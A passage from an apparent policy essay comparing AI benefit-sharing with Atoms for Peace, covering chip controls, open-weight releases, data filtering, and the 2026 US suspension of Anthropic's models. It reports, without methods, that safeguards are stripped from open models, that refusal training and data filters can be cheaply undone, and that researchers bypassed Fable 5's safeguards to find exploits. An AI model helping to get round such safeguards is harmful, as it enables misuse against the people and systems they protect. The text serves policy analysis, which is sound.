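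The rule also formally abolished the export-control category that the Biden administration had planned to use for some model weights. A recipient of a model's weights can run the model without doing any large-scale training.

### Can China make its own?

Suppliers lose control of an input once a rival can produce enough of it. By 1957 the Soviet Union and Britain both had nuclear material to export. China is the obvious candidate to become such a rival in AI chips, but it is still far behind.

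Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each chip is also much weaker, so their combined computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Huawei has built a $6.4 billion data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, the site could train Grok 4 in about four months. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is roughly fourteen times as powerful, could do it in little more than a week.

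Huawei's main problem is getting enough memory. Its best chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects chips made in 2026 to use up the stockpile. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise the 2028 figure only to about 11 per cent. China also cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will build its own before 2030.

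The concentration may be temporary, as AI Frontiers says, but on these estimates it will last at least until the end of the decade, which is long enough for governments to negotiate over it.

The United States could also give up the advantage by choice. In January 2026 it set terms for selling some advanced chips to China, capping shipments of each product at half the number going to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A decision to allow exports on that scale matters more than smuggling at the level of the past two years.

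### What a leaky chokepoint is still good for

AI Frontiers accepts that export controls buy time before competitors catch up, and argues that the real question is how to use it. The figures above give a rough estimate of that time. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, China could match an American model after about 23 months without acquiring another chip. If China's stock of compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 12 months. This estimate is crude because it assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest run and learn the better algorithms at the same time. One or two years is shorter than the delay that refusing to share reactors might have caused in India.

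But Belfield expects stockpiled chips to fall behind quickly, so the delay would recur for as long as the frontier needs ever more compute. Plutonium is worse in this respect, because a country that diverts 8 kilograms has them for good. Chips' rapid ageing makes them hard to count, but it also reduces what a recipient can gain by breaking an agreement.

Another advantage of chips over uranium is that the useful amount can be far smaller than the dangerous amount. The national health service in the earlier example needed 80 chips, while a training run the size of Grok 4's needs more than a thousand times as many. A supplier could therefore provide small quantities freely while restricting the largest clusters. Reactor fuel offers no such margin, because most of the separation work needed for a bomb has already gone into it. But large clusters use the same chips as small ones, so someone has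 to make sure that a few hundred modest shipments are not combined into a large cluster.

CNAS proposes keeping the largest training runs in the United States and its closest allies, while partners elsewhere receive less powerful computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Drawing partly on the NPT, it proposes a worldwide system that could stop any training run above an agreed size, using registers of chips, export controls and limits built into the hardware.

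They recognise that better algorithms would soon outdate any fixed limit, so they propose that experts revise it regularly, lowering it when tests find a model that reaches a known level of ability with less compute. That would keep the limit meaningful, but it would cover more and more people. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP as one possible starting point, which is a fiftieth of Grok 4's total and would take about 2,200 H100s three months. An agency could probably monitor the few dozen companies that can assemble 100,000 chips. If a couple of thousand chips were enough to reach the limit, the agency would have to deal with universities, banks and many ordinary cloud customers.

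The strongest point in the AI Frontiers argument is that many consequential uses don't need a frontier model. If a model a year or two behind is good enough for crime, or for most military planning, a country can do without the chips that suppliers control. An agreement based on chips could still cover dangers that appear first in the largest systems, such as an autonomous system that its operators cannot control. It would give governments a year or two to prepare before almost anyone could afford to train a system with the same abilities.

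## What if the shared technology can be copied and never returned?

Chip controls matter less to someone who already has a finished model's weights, so before sharing weights, a supplier has to consider whether it could ever get them back. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States could recover the uranium it had shared, slowly and with the recipient's help, but not published papers or what foreign scientists had learned.

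### Uranium that could go home

The early research-reactor agreements required recipients to return used fuel to the Atomic Energy Commission without altering it, which ruled out extracting the plutonium. In late March 1975, as North Vietnamese troops approached Da Lat, two American specialists unloaded South Vietnam's research reactor and flew the fuel out of the country. The reactor restarted in the 1980s on Soviet fuel, the last of which went back to Russia in 2013.

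Most fuel was not returned so easily. After Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear material in 1964, sales gradually replaced leases. The United States also exported a lot of fuel enriched to 90 per cent or more, which helps a small reactor produce more neutrons. By 1993, about 17.5 tonnes of American highly enriched uranium was abroad, enough for several hundred bombs by the IAEA's measure. Congress's audit office later reported that officials could verify the location of only 1.16 tonnes.

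In 1978 the United States began helping reactors switch to fuel enriched below 20 per cent, which is not practical for a bomb. But it stopped taking back highly enriched used fuel in 1988 and resumed only in 1996. The 1996 programme was due to end in 2009, but officials extended it by ten years, and by longer for a few reactors. It covered about 5.2 of the 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium the United States had exported. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general expected the programme to recover only half of that 5.2 tonnes and found no effort to recover the other 12.3 tonnes, much of it in allied countries such as Germany and France. By the mid-2010s, the United States had recovered a little over 1.2 tonnes.

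The Soviet Union had also supplied highly enriched fuel to friendly countries. In August 2002 a plane carried 48 kilograms of it from a research institute near Belgrade to Russia. This was the first shipment of a joint programme that the United States largely paid for. Over the next fourteen years, fourteen countries sent back about two tonnes.

Some recipients refused to return their uranium. Iran kept about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States had supplied for a reactor in Tehran in the 1960s. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its Soviet material and sent some of it back, but stopped in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions. Recovering uranium took decades and a good deal of American money, and it depended on the recipient's consent, but a country no longer had the uranium it returned.

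### Knowledge that could not

Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, presided over the Geneva conference of August 1955, which scientists from 73 countries attended. The proceedings contained more than a thousand papers, including American and French ones that described how to separate plutonium from used fuel chemically. India's Trombay plant used the same basic process to extract the plutonium for the country's 1974 nuclear explosion.

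Training was just as permanent. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers in 1955. Over the next two decades, about 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers trained or worked at American nuclear facilities. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991, trained at Argonne. Canada could stop supplying India after the 1974 test, but Indian engineers still had the knowledge they had gained abroad.

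The recipient of an open-weight model can run it at home without the supplier, as with a research reactor, but the model spreads like a Geneva conference paper. A reactor stays in one place, and the supplier can contact its operator. In practice, anyone who has read a published paper keeps what they learned from it, and reaching one more reader adds no expense.

In one respect, open weights give away more than the papers did. Indian engineers who had read about plutonium separation still had to design and build a plant, which took years. Someone who downloads a model has a working product, and its developer has already paid for the most expensive step.

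### What happens after a release

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If each weight takes up half a byte, a common compressed format, the whole model is about 1.5 terabytes. It would fit on an ordinary external drive and take a little over three hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

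The developer can't see what people do with their copies. A website may count downloads, but it doesn't record who passes the file on, how people change the model or what they ask it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found that users had deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of model versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI delayed its open model, gpt-oss, in July 2025 for more safety testing, but hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since.

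Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and larger products built on it must carry its branding, according to TechInformed. Neither condition applies to an organisation that uses the model internally. The terms protect Moonshot's revenue, but Moonshot would not learn from them if a defence ministry were running K3 on its own computers, and it could not switch the model off.

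Some limits on use remain. A model of 1.5 terabytes needs 19 Nvidia H100 chips to hold it in memory, so a user would need three of the eight-chip servers in the health example. Buying them would cost about $1.2 million, but renting 24 chips at $4 an hour each would cost $96 an hour. That expense would stop many individuals from using the model heavily, but hardly any governments or serious criminal groups. A user also has to be able to set up the servers and know what to ask. Skill matters less for removing safeguards, because other people have already published modified copies.

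Open models also age, but this reduces the risk less than it does with chips. A two-year-old model may be useless for competing with the frontier, but it can still do everything it could when it was released. Software companies can fix the flaws an old model can exploit, but if the model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, that explanation will be just as useful in ten years.

### How far behind open models are

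Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he took its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it.

| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models when its weights came out |
|---|---|
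| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The lag grows until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. These figures all compare publicly available models. The closed developers may have had equally good systems in private for some time before releasing them.

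The gap is much shorter than the one or two years that the American advantage in compute would suggest. Chinese developers may have made up part of the difference through distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argues that large-scale distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier even without enough chips. Smuggled chips may also have helped. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Either way, governments that rely on chip controls should expect only months of warning, perhaps as few as two, before a frontier capability becomes freely available.

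### Can a developer leave the dangerous part out?

If nobody can recall a model after its release, the developer might at least remove its most dangerous abilities first. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

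Moonshot tested the result on its own set of tasks, which involve exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent of them, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, K3. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model was still far better at hacking than K3. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so an attacker could download that one instead.

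Hacking is probably a hard case for this approach, because finding and fixing bugs takes much of the same skill as exploiting them. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, also describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with extensive further training, so the cuts presumably affected only that later training and left whatever K3 had already learned. Biology may be easier, since dangerous knowledge there often consists of specific experimental results that a model is unlikely to work out.

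Leaving such material out of the training data seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard than teaching a finished model to refuse. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers had reversed refusal training with fewer than 100 training examples.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total. These filtered models did poorly on a test of relevant but harmless biology and as well as the unfiltered models on other subjects. When the researchers then trained them on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added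 after training. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with the question.

Running ten thousand steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone with a suitable dataset could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, as did some of O'Brien's co-authors.

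Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein models, which biologists use to predict how a mutation will change a protein. When they left out viral proteins, the models became worse at predictions about those proteins but remained as good at the rest. The effect was strongest in the largest models. Restoring the lost ability in a model with 3 billion parameters took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79.

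In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents while it learned everything else. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, undoing this combined treatment took about 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it seems to grow with model size.

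Even so, the 20-fold figure is only about 2 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for the filter. Training on that many tokens would take one H100 roughly a minute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. The 20-fold figure is based on how well the model predicted medical text. On medical exam questions, the treated model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of longer tests.

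All these models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3, and restoring an ability to a frontier model could cost far more. An attacker also needs the missing data and some knowledge of how to train a model. Filtering could therefore stop a fair number of careless or unskilled people. But a government has the data, the engineers and the money, and the bargains O'Keefe and Belfield propose are between governments.

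Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel was the nuclear equivalent of filtering, since it also kept most of the benefit and removed most of the danger. But a country needs an enrichment plant to reverse that conversion, whereas it could reverse the filters researchers have tested so far for less than the price of a health worker's phone.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3's performance alarmed people in Washington, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July technology companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed a little later.

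The signatories argued that open models let hospitals, universities and small firms adapt AI to their needs, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. They accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They pointed out that closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders can't detect. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) added that penalising open models at home would let other countries lead in them.

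Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and wrote that the company had never asked for a ban. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do little for safety, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. China would have to take part for this to work.

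His main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a reasonable case on software, since a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it, although many hospitals and small firms install fixes late. Their case looks weaker in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

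Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position. It estimates the closed companies' lead at about six months, and expects they could use this time to warn of a danger and prepare for it. The lead is shorter by Raschka's figures, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind at its release. Two months may be enough to repair the most important software, but not to make a vaccine and give it to everyone.

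The government did not ban the release of models, according to Mozilla. That left each developer to decide whether to release its model, and Transformer notes that developers have no shared standards for making that decision.

### Opening a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers, so that developers don't have to choose between fully open and fully closed. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, describes how that could work. The company would first give a limited group monitored access over the internet, then extend that access to the public. It could also let customers train the model further on the company's servers, where it could still watch for misuse and cut them off. It would publish the weights last, if the evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. Meanwhile, security teams could fix weaknesses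 the model exposed.

Thinking Machines tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and had four outside organisations examine them. Because users can remove a model's refusals, it made versions that complied with harmful requests and measured what they could do. It found that neither model was likely to add much risk beyond that of the open models already available to download.

This test is sensible for one release but could fail over many. If every developer compares its model with the best open one available, each step may look small while the overall danger keeps rising. Moonshot could describe K3.1 Pro as staying within existing limits partly because DeepSeek's model had already scored higher. Thinking Machines accepts that showing no advance over existing models is not enough by itself, but it has not yet said what evidence would make it stop.

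A more cautious United States might have shared nuclear technology in similar stages, with isotopes first and reactors later. After the final stage, however, the supplier can never go back to an earlier one. Competition also discourages waiting, because a rival may publish a better model while a company spends four months on staged access.

### Influence without conditions

A developer that publishes its model's weights asks nothing of other governments, but it might still gain something from them. Countries that see access to AI as a matter of fairness prefer a free model to an offer that requires inspections. A free model also eases some of the worry about dependence that Wiaterek and Snoeij describe, because the supplier can't take it away.

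Mozilla gives examples of what people do with this freedom. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model and published everything, including the data. These examples are good evidence that openness is useful, but weaker evidence that it earns a foreign supplier any goodwill, because the Māori broadcaster and the Swiss consortium built their own models.

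Goodwill is also hard to direct. The best open-weight model is currently Chinese, so China may get much of the credit for free AI. And gratitude doesn't commit a government to anything. If a government later misuses a model, the developer could stop publishing new ones, but that would punish every other user as well.

Openness might do more to set standards. Engineers who trained at American laboratories in the 1950s learned American methods, and most of the world's power reactors now use designs cooled by ordinary water, which American companies promoted. But the papers and courses were only part of the reason, because countries such as Sweden also wanted the cheap American fuel, and once they had built one of these reactors they needed that fuel for decades. A company that builds on one open model can often switch to another within weeks, so the first developer's formats and safety habits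 may not last. Tests are more likely to become common practice, because any government's safety institute can download an open model and check a published result itself.

The larger effect of open models on the bargains is to reduce what suppliers can ask for in return for access. If a free model is only two to six months behind, a supplier that asks for inspection in return for hosted access is offering those months, plus the chips and engineers needed to run either model. At Geneva the United States gave away a great deal and still had something to bargain with, because it kept enrichment secret and every American-designed power reactor needed enriched fuel.

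## Can the threat of cutting off access secure cooperation?

A power station needs fresh fuel every year or two, so the United States kept some influence over a country long after delivering its reactor. A bargain over AI would need similar leverage because, as O'Keefe warned, recipients might take the benefits and then leave. But the supplier could also cut off a country that has done nothing wrong. Access has to be easy to withdraw from governments that break the terms and dependable for those that keep them, because a government that expects to lose access regardless has less reason to comply.

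### When does it pay to comply?

A small model, made up for this comparison and using invented numbers, illustrates how these requirements interact. Suppose a country receives an AI service under certain conditions and decides each year whether to comply.

- b is the yearly benefit while the country complies and has access.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the weight the country gives to next year compared with this year. At 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today.
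- p is the chance each year that the supplier cuts the country off anyway.
- s is the share of the benefit the country keeps after any cut-off, from what it still holds or can get elsewhere.
- d is the one-off gain from breaking the terms, after which the supplier cuts the country off at once.

Each year of access is worth (1 − s)b more than a year without it. Next year's advantage counts for only δ as much as this year's, and there is only a 1 − p chance that the country will still have access to enjoy it. Each year therefore adds δ(1 − p) times as much as the year before. Adding up the series shows that the country complies if

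(1 − s)b / (1 − δ(1 − p)) ≥ d

The left-hand side is the value of continued access, which the country gives up if it breaks the terms. The table uses b = 10, δ = 0.9 and d = 30.

| Share kept after a cut-off (s) | Yearly chance of an undeserved cut-off (p) | Value of continued access | Does the country comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | About 29 | No |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | No |
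| 1 | Any | 0 | No |

When p rises from 0 to 0.2, the country cheats because it expects to lose access soon anyway and so has less to protect, even though the punishment for cheating is no milder. With s at 0.2, the country starts cheating once p exceeds about 0.185.

An unreliable supplier needs its customers to depend on it more than a reliable one does. If a country faces no risk of being cut off while it complies, it will comply even if it could keep 70 per cent of the benefit after a cut-off. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be cut off anyway, it will comply only if it would keep less than about 43 per cent. But a country that worries about being cut off will try to become less dependent.

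### Weights, chips and hosted access

For openly released weights, s is close to 1, because the developer can't take them back. A supplier can lower s by giving weights to a government privately and promising each new version. If the old model loses half its remaining value every year compared with the newest one, a country cut off from updates would lose about 82 (with p at 0), even though it keeps everything it has received. If the old model loses only 2 per cent a year, as it might in a clinic, the loss is about 15. Threatening to withhold updates does not work with open releases, since a country in breach could download the next version like anyone else.

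A recipient that breaks the agreement would at first keep much of the benefit of its exported chips, because they would go on running. But it would get no more of them, and its stock would fall behind. The threat of a cut-off would therefore do more to deter a government that wants to stay near the frontier for years than one that needs the chips for a single 90-day training run. Belfield's plan includes a feature that stops a chip unless outside approval continues. This would greatly reduce the benefit a recipient keeps after a breach, but it would also give recipients more reason to fear an undeserved cut-off.

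A supplier can end hosted access within hours, but the harm depends on what else the country can use. A health service could probably switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and keep most of the benefit, perhaps 90% (s = 0.9). A team that defends a power grid against hackers may need the best model available, and might keep only 20% (s = 0.2). The threat of ending hosted access therefore gives a supplier leverage mainly over users who need a frontier model.

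The model assumes that the supplier notices every breach and is willing to act on it. If the supplier acted on only one breach in three, the 80 in the table would fall to about 27, which is too little to secure compliance. The model also assumes that every cut-off is permanent and leaves out the supplier's own losses, such as sales and goodwill. Finally, it holds s fixed, although a government that distrusts its supplier can spend money to raise it.

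### Fuel for Tarapur

After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the United States had to decide whether to cut off India's supply of nuclear fuel. Tarapur, north of Bombay, was India's first nuclear power station and had two American-built reactors. Under a 1963 cooperation agreement, the United States would supply all the station's fuel and India would use no other, according to a message from President Carter reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. The arrangement was to last thirty years, ThePrint reports. The plutonium for the explosion had come from the CIRUS research reactor, not from Tarapur, which was under international inspection.

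The Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978 required countries importing US nuclear fuel to allow inspection of all their nuclear activities. After a grace period, this requirement also applied to exports under existing agreements, and India would not accept it. Deliveries to India were already late. In March 1978, the Indian government told members of Parliament that 7.6 tonnes of uranium due the previous September had been delayed because the US Congress was still considering the bill, according to the record of the Indian Parliament (1978). India's ambassador had warned American officials that without the fuel there could be blackouts in Gujarat, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Carter eventually authorised that shipment by executive order.

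India's next two applications covered nearly 40 tonnes of uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) describes the fuel in the first as enriched to at most 2.7 per cent, far too little for a bomb. The commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, voted unanimously against both applications, Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The commission had concluded that the Act's grace period did not cover them, according to the Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Counsel to the President* (1980).

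Carter overrode the commission on 19 June, arguing in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980) that withholding the fuel would seriously damage American nonproliferation aims. On 18 September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to reject the shipment. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, opponents of the shipment argued that it would encourage the spread of weapons, and supporters replied that India was being punished for its ties to the Soviet Union. Only a vote by both houses could stop the President, and the Senate narrowly backed him. The White House said in *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (Carter, 1980) that the decision would help its talks with India about inspecting all the country's nuclear facilities.

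India did not agree to that, and it had little reason to. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* describes its dependence on American nuclear supplies as "almost negligible". The United States had supplied only one of India's fifteen major nuclear facilities. If all fifteen mattered equally, India would have lost one-fifteenth of the benefit after a cut-off, so continued access would be worth only about 7 in the model. That understates Tarapur's importance, as the warning about Gujarat suggests. But Washington was asking India to open its whole nuclear programme, including its weapons option, to keep one power station running.

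The two governments also disagreed about who had broken the bargain. Many in Congress thought that India had done so by exploding a device and refusing inspections. An Indian editorial of the period, Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, accepted that the United States had not formally broken its contract but argued that the new law had "in effect abrogated" it. Both sides had a case, since India had arguably broken its promise about CIRUS but had kept to the terms at Tarapur. An AI agreement could avoid some of this trouble by specifying whether misconduct elsewhere counts as a breach and whether the supplier's legislature can add conditions later.

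India won approval for the fuel in 1980, but the timing of deliveries remained uncertain. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, written that October, reports that India's foreign minister wanted the second shipment at once and blamed past delays for the Tarapur station running below full capacity. Muskie had asked officials to find out when India really needed the shipment. American and Indian officials were soon discussing whether to end the arrangement. In 1982 they agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and the station stayed under inspection.

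Earlier in 1980, Carter had extended a waiver for a year so that the United States could keep supplying Euratom, which also had not met one of the new law's requirements. He argued that being a dependable supplier of energy would make other countries more willing to accept limits on proliferation.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. In a letter on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either version without a licence. The letter contained a threat of criminal and civil penalties but no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried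 by News Times (2026).

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including the open-weight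 Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests are right, the order denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's fullest public account. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). No other departments had conducted a review, and he said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

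Commerce restored access in stages, first allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations on 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed, DW reports.

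Foreign users had broken no terms, and the government objected only to the provider's safeguards, so for those users this was the kind of undeserved cut-off that p stands for. It was also short. If the country in the model had a one-in-five chance each year of losing access for nineteen days instead of permanently, the value of continued access would fall only from 80 to about 79. The direct loss was therefore modest for most users, who could still use Anthropic's other models. Cyber defenders in allied countries lost more, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

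The suspension's larger effect was on what governments expect in the future. Nobody outside the US government can say how likely another suspension is, or whether it would end as quickly. OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so a customer could not escape the risk by moving to another American company.

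India's fuel for Tarapur had to pass an independent commission, the President and both houses of Congress. That caused long delays, but India could follow the argument and lobby the people who would decide. In 2026, by contrast, one department could cut off access in a day through a private letter. This makes a threat against a real offender more credible, but it also makes an undeserved cut-off easier.

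The order may have gone beyond what the law allows. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, such as Russia and China, yet covered nearly all foreigners. The essay also argues that prompting a hosted model and receiving an answer probably doesn't count as an export, because the user never receives the weights. Handing over the weights probably would count. If the courts agreed, American export law would be weakest over hosted access, the form of sharing that is easiest to stop.

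### The argument for sovereignty

Many governments had worried about such a cut-off before it happened. In February, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counted nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries aimed at "sovereign AI", meaning national control over models, computing and data, up from about 40 projects in roughly 30 countries in late 2024. By then the US government was also promoting sovereign AI, as packages of American chips, cloud services and models that a country could run under its own rules.

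The sovereignty gap is the difference between that offer and what many of these governments want. A buyer could decide how to configure the system, but the chips, the frontier models and much of the cloud infrastructure would remain under American control. The United States had not promised buyers uninterrupted access, or a right to keep operating the system if American policy changed. Chavez thinks some gap is unavoidable for any country in America's position, but its size depends, in his view, on whether partners trust the United States to keep its rules steady.

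After the suspension, European politicians talked of an American "kill switch". President Macron of France said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access, according to DW. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. According to Chavez's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, in Consensus Drift, the order also reportedly reached the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order cut off people who were already doing the kind of safety work that a bargain would require.

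Some critics connect the suspension directly with the nuclear precedent. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an opinion essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Zeeshan Ahmad argues that Washington's nuclear expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction", and never really shared. He cites decades of American sanctions on Pakistan and warns universities and hospitals in the Global South that they have access to AI on the same terms.

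The essay leaves out that Pakistan was building a bomb, which the sanctions were meant to prevent. A supplier that never cut anyone off could not make access conditional on cooperation. But Ahmad has a point about the supplier's discretion, because Washington waived sanctions on Pakistan for much of the 1980s, when it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. If enforcement depends on what else the supplier needs at the time, a recipient learns little about how to keep its access.

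Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days after the order, notes that the reaction abroad to the suspension was mostly about American control and much less about the danger the government had cited. That is a problem for any safety bargain, since governments will be slower to accept conditions they see as a means of control.

Each successful sovereign AI project weakens the threat of a cut-off, including against countries that break the rules. The threat will probably weaken more slowly than the number of projects suggests. The Stanford memo finds that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, and India's programme still relies on American chips.

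### Making supply more dependable

Chavez proposes an "assurance layer." The supplier would state in advance when it may suspend service, and customers would have the right to move their systems elsewhere if policy changed. He does not want an absolute guarantee, because the United States should not have to supply a country that becomes an adversary.

In the model, these measures have opposite effects on the value of continued access. Clear suspension rules that cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, with s still at 0.2, would raise that value from 29 to 55. If a right to move elsewhere then raised s to 0.5, the value would fall to about 34. The country would still comply, and it would have much less to fear from a mistake. If more generous exit rights raised s to 0.6, the country would no longer comply.

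Rules of this kind need a government willing to be bound by them. While the models were still unavailable, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what criteria would restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic wanted a process set out in law. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

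France tried another approach at the G7 summit in June, where Macron discussed with other leaders and AI companies how "trusted partners" abroad could use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). A list of trusted partners would protect a country only as long as Washington kept it on the list. Rich allies would probably join first, while the countries that benefit-sharing is meant to help have less to offer in return.

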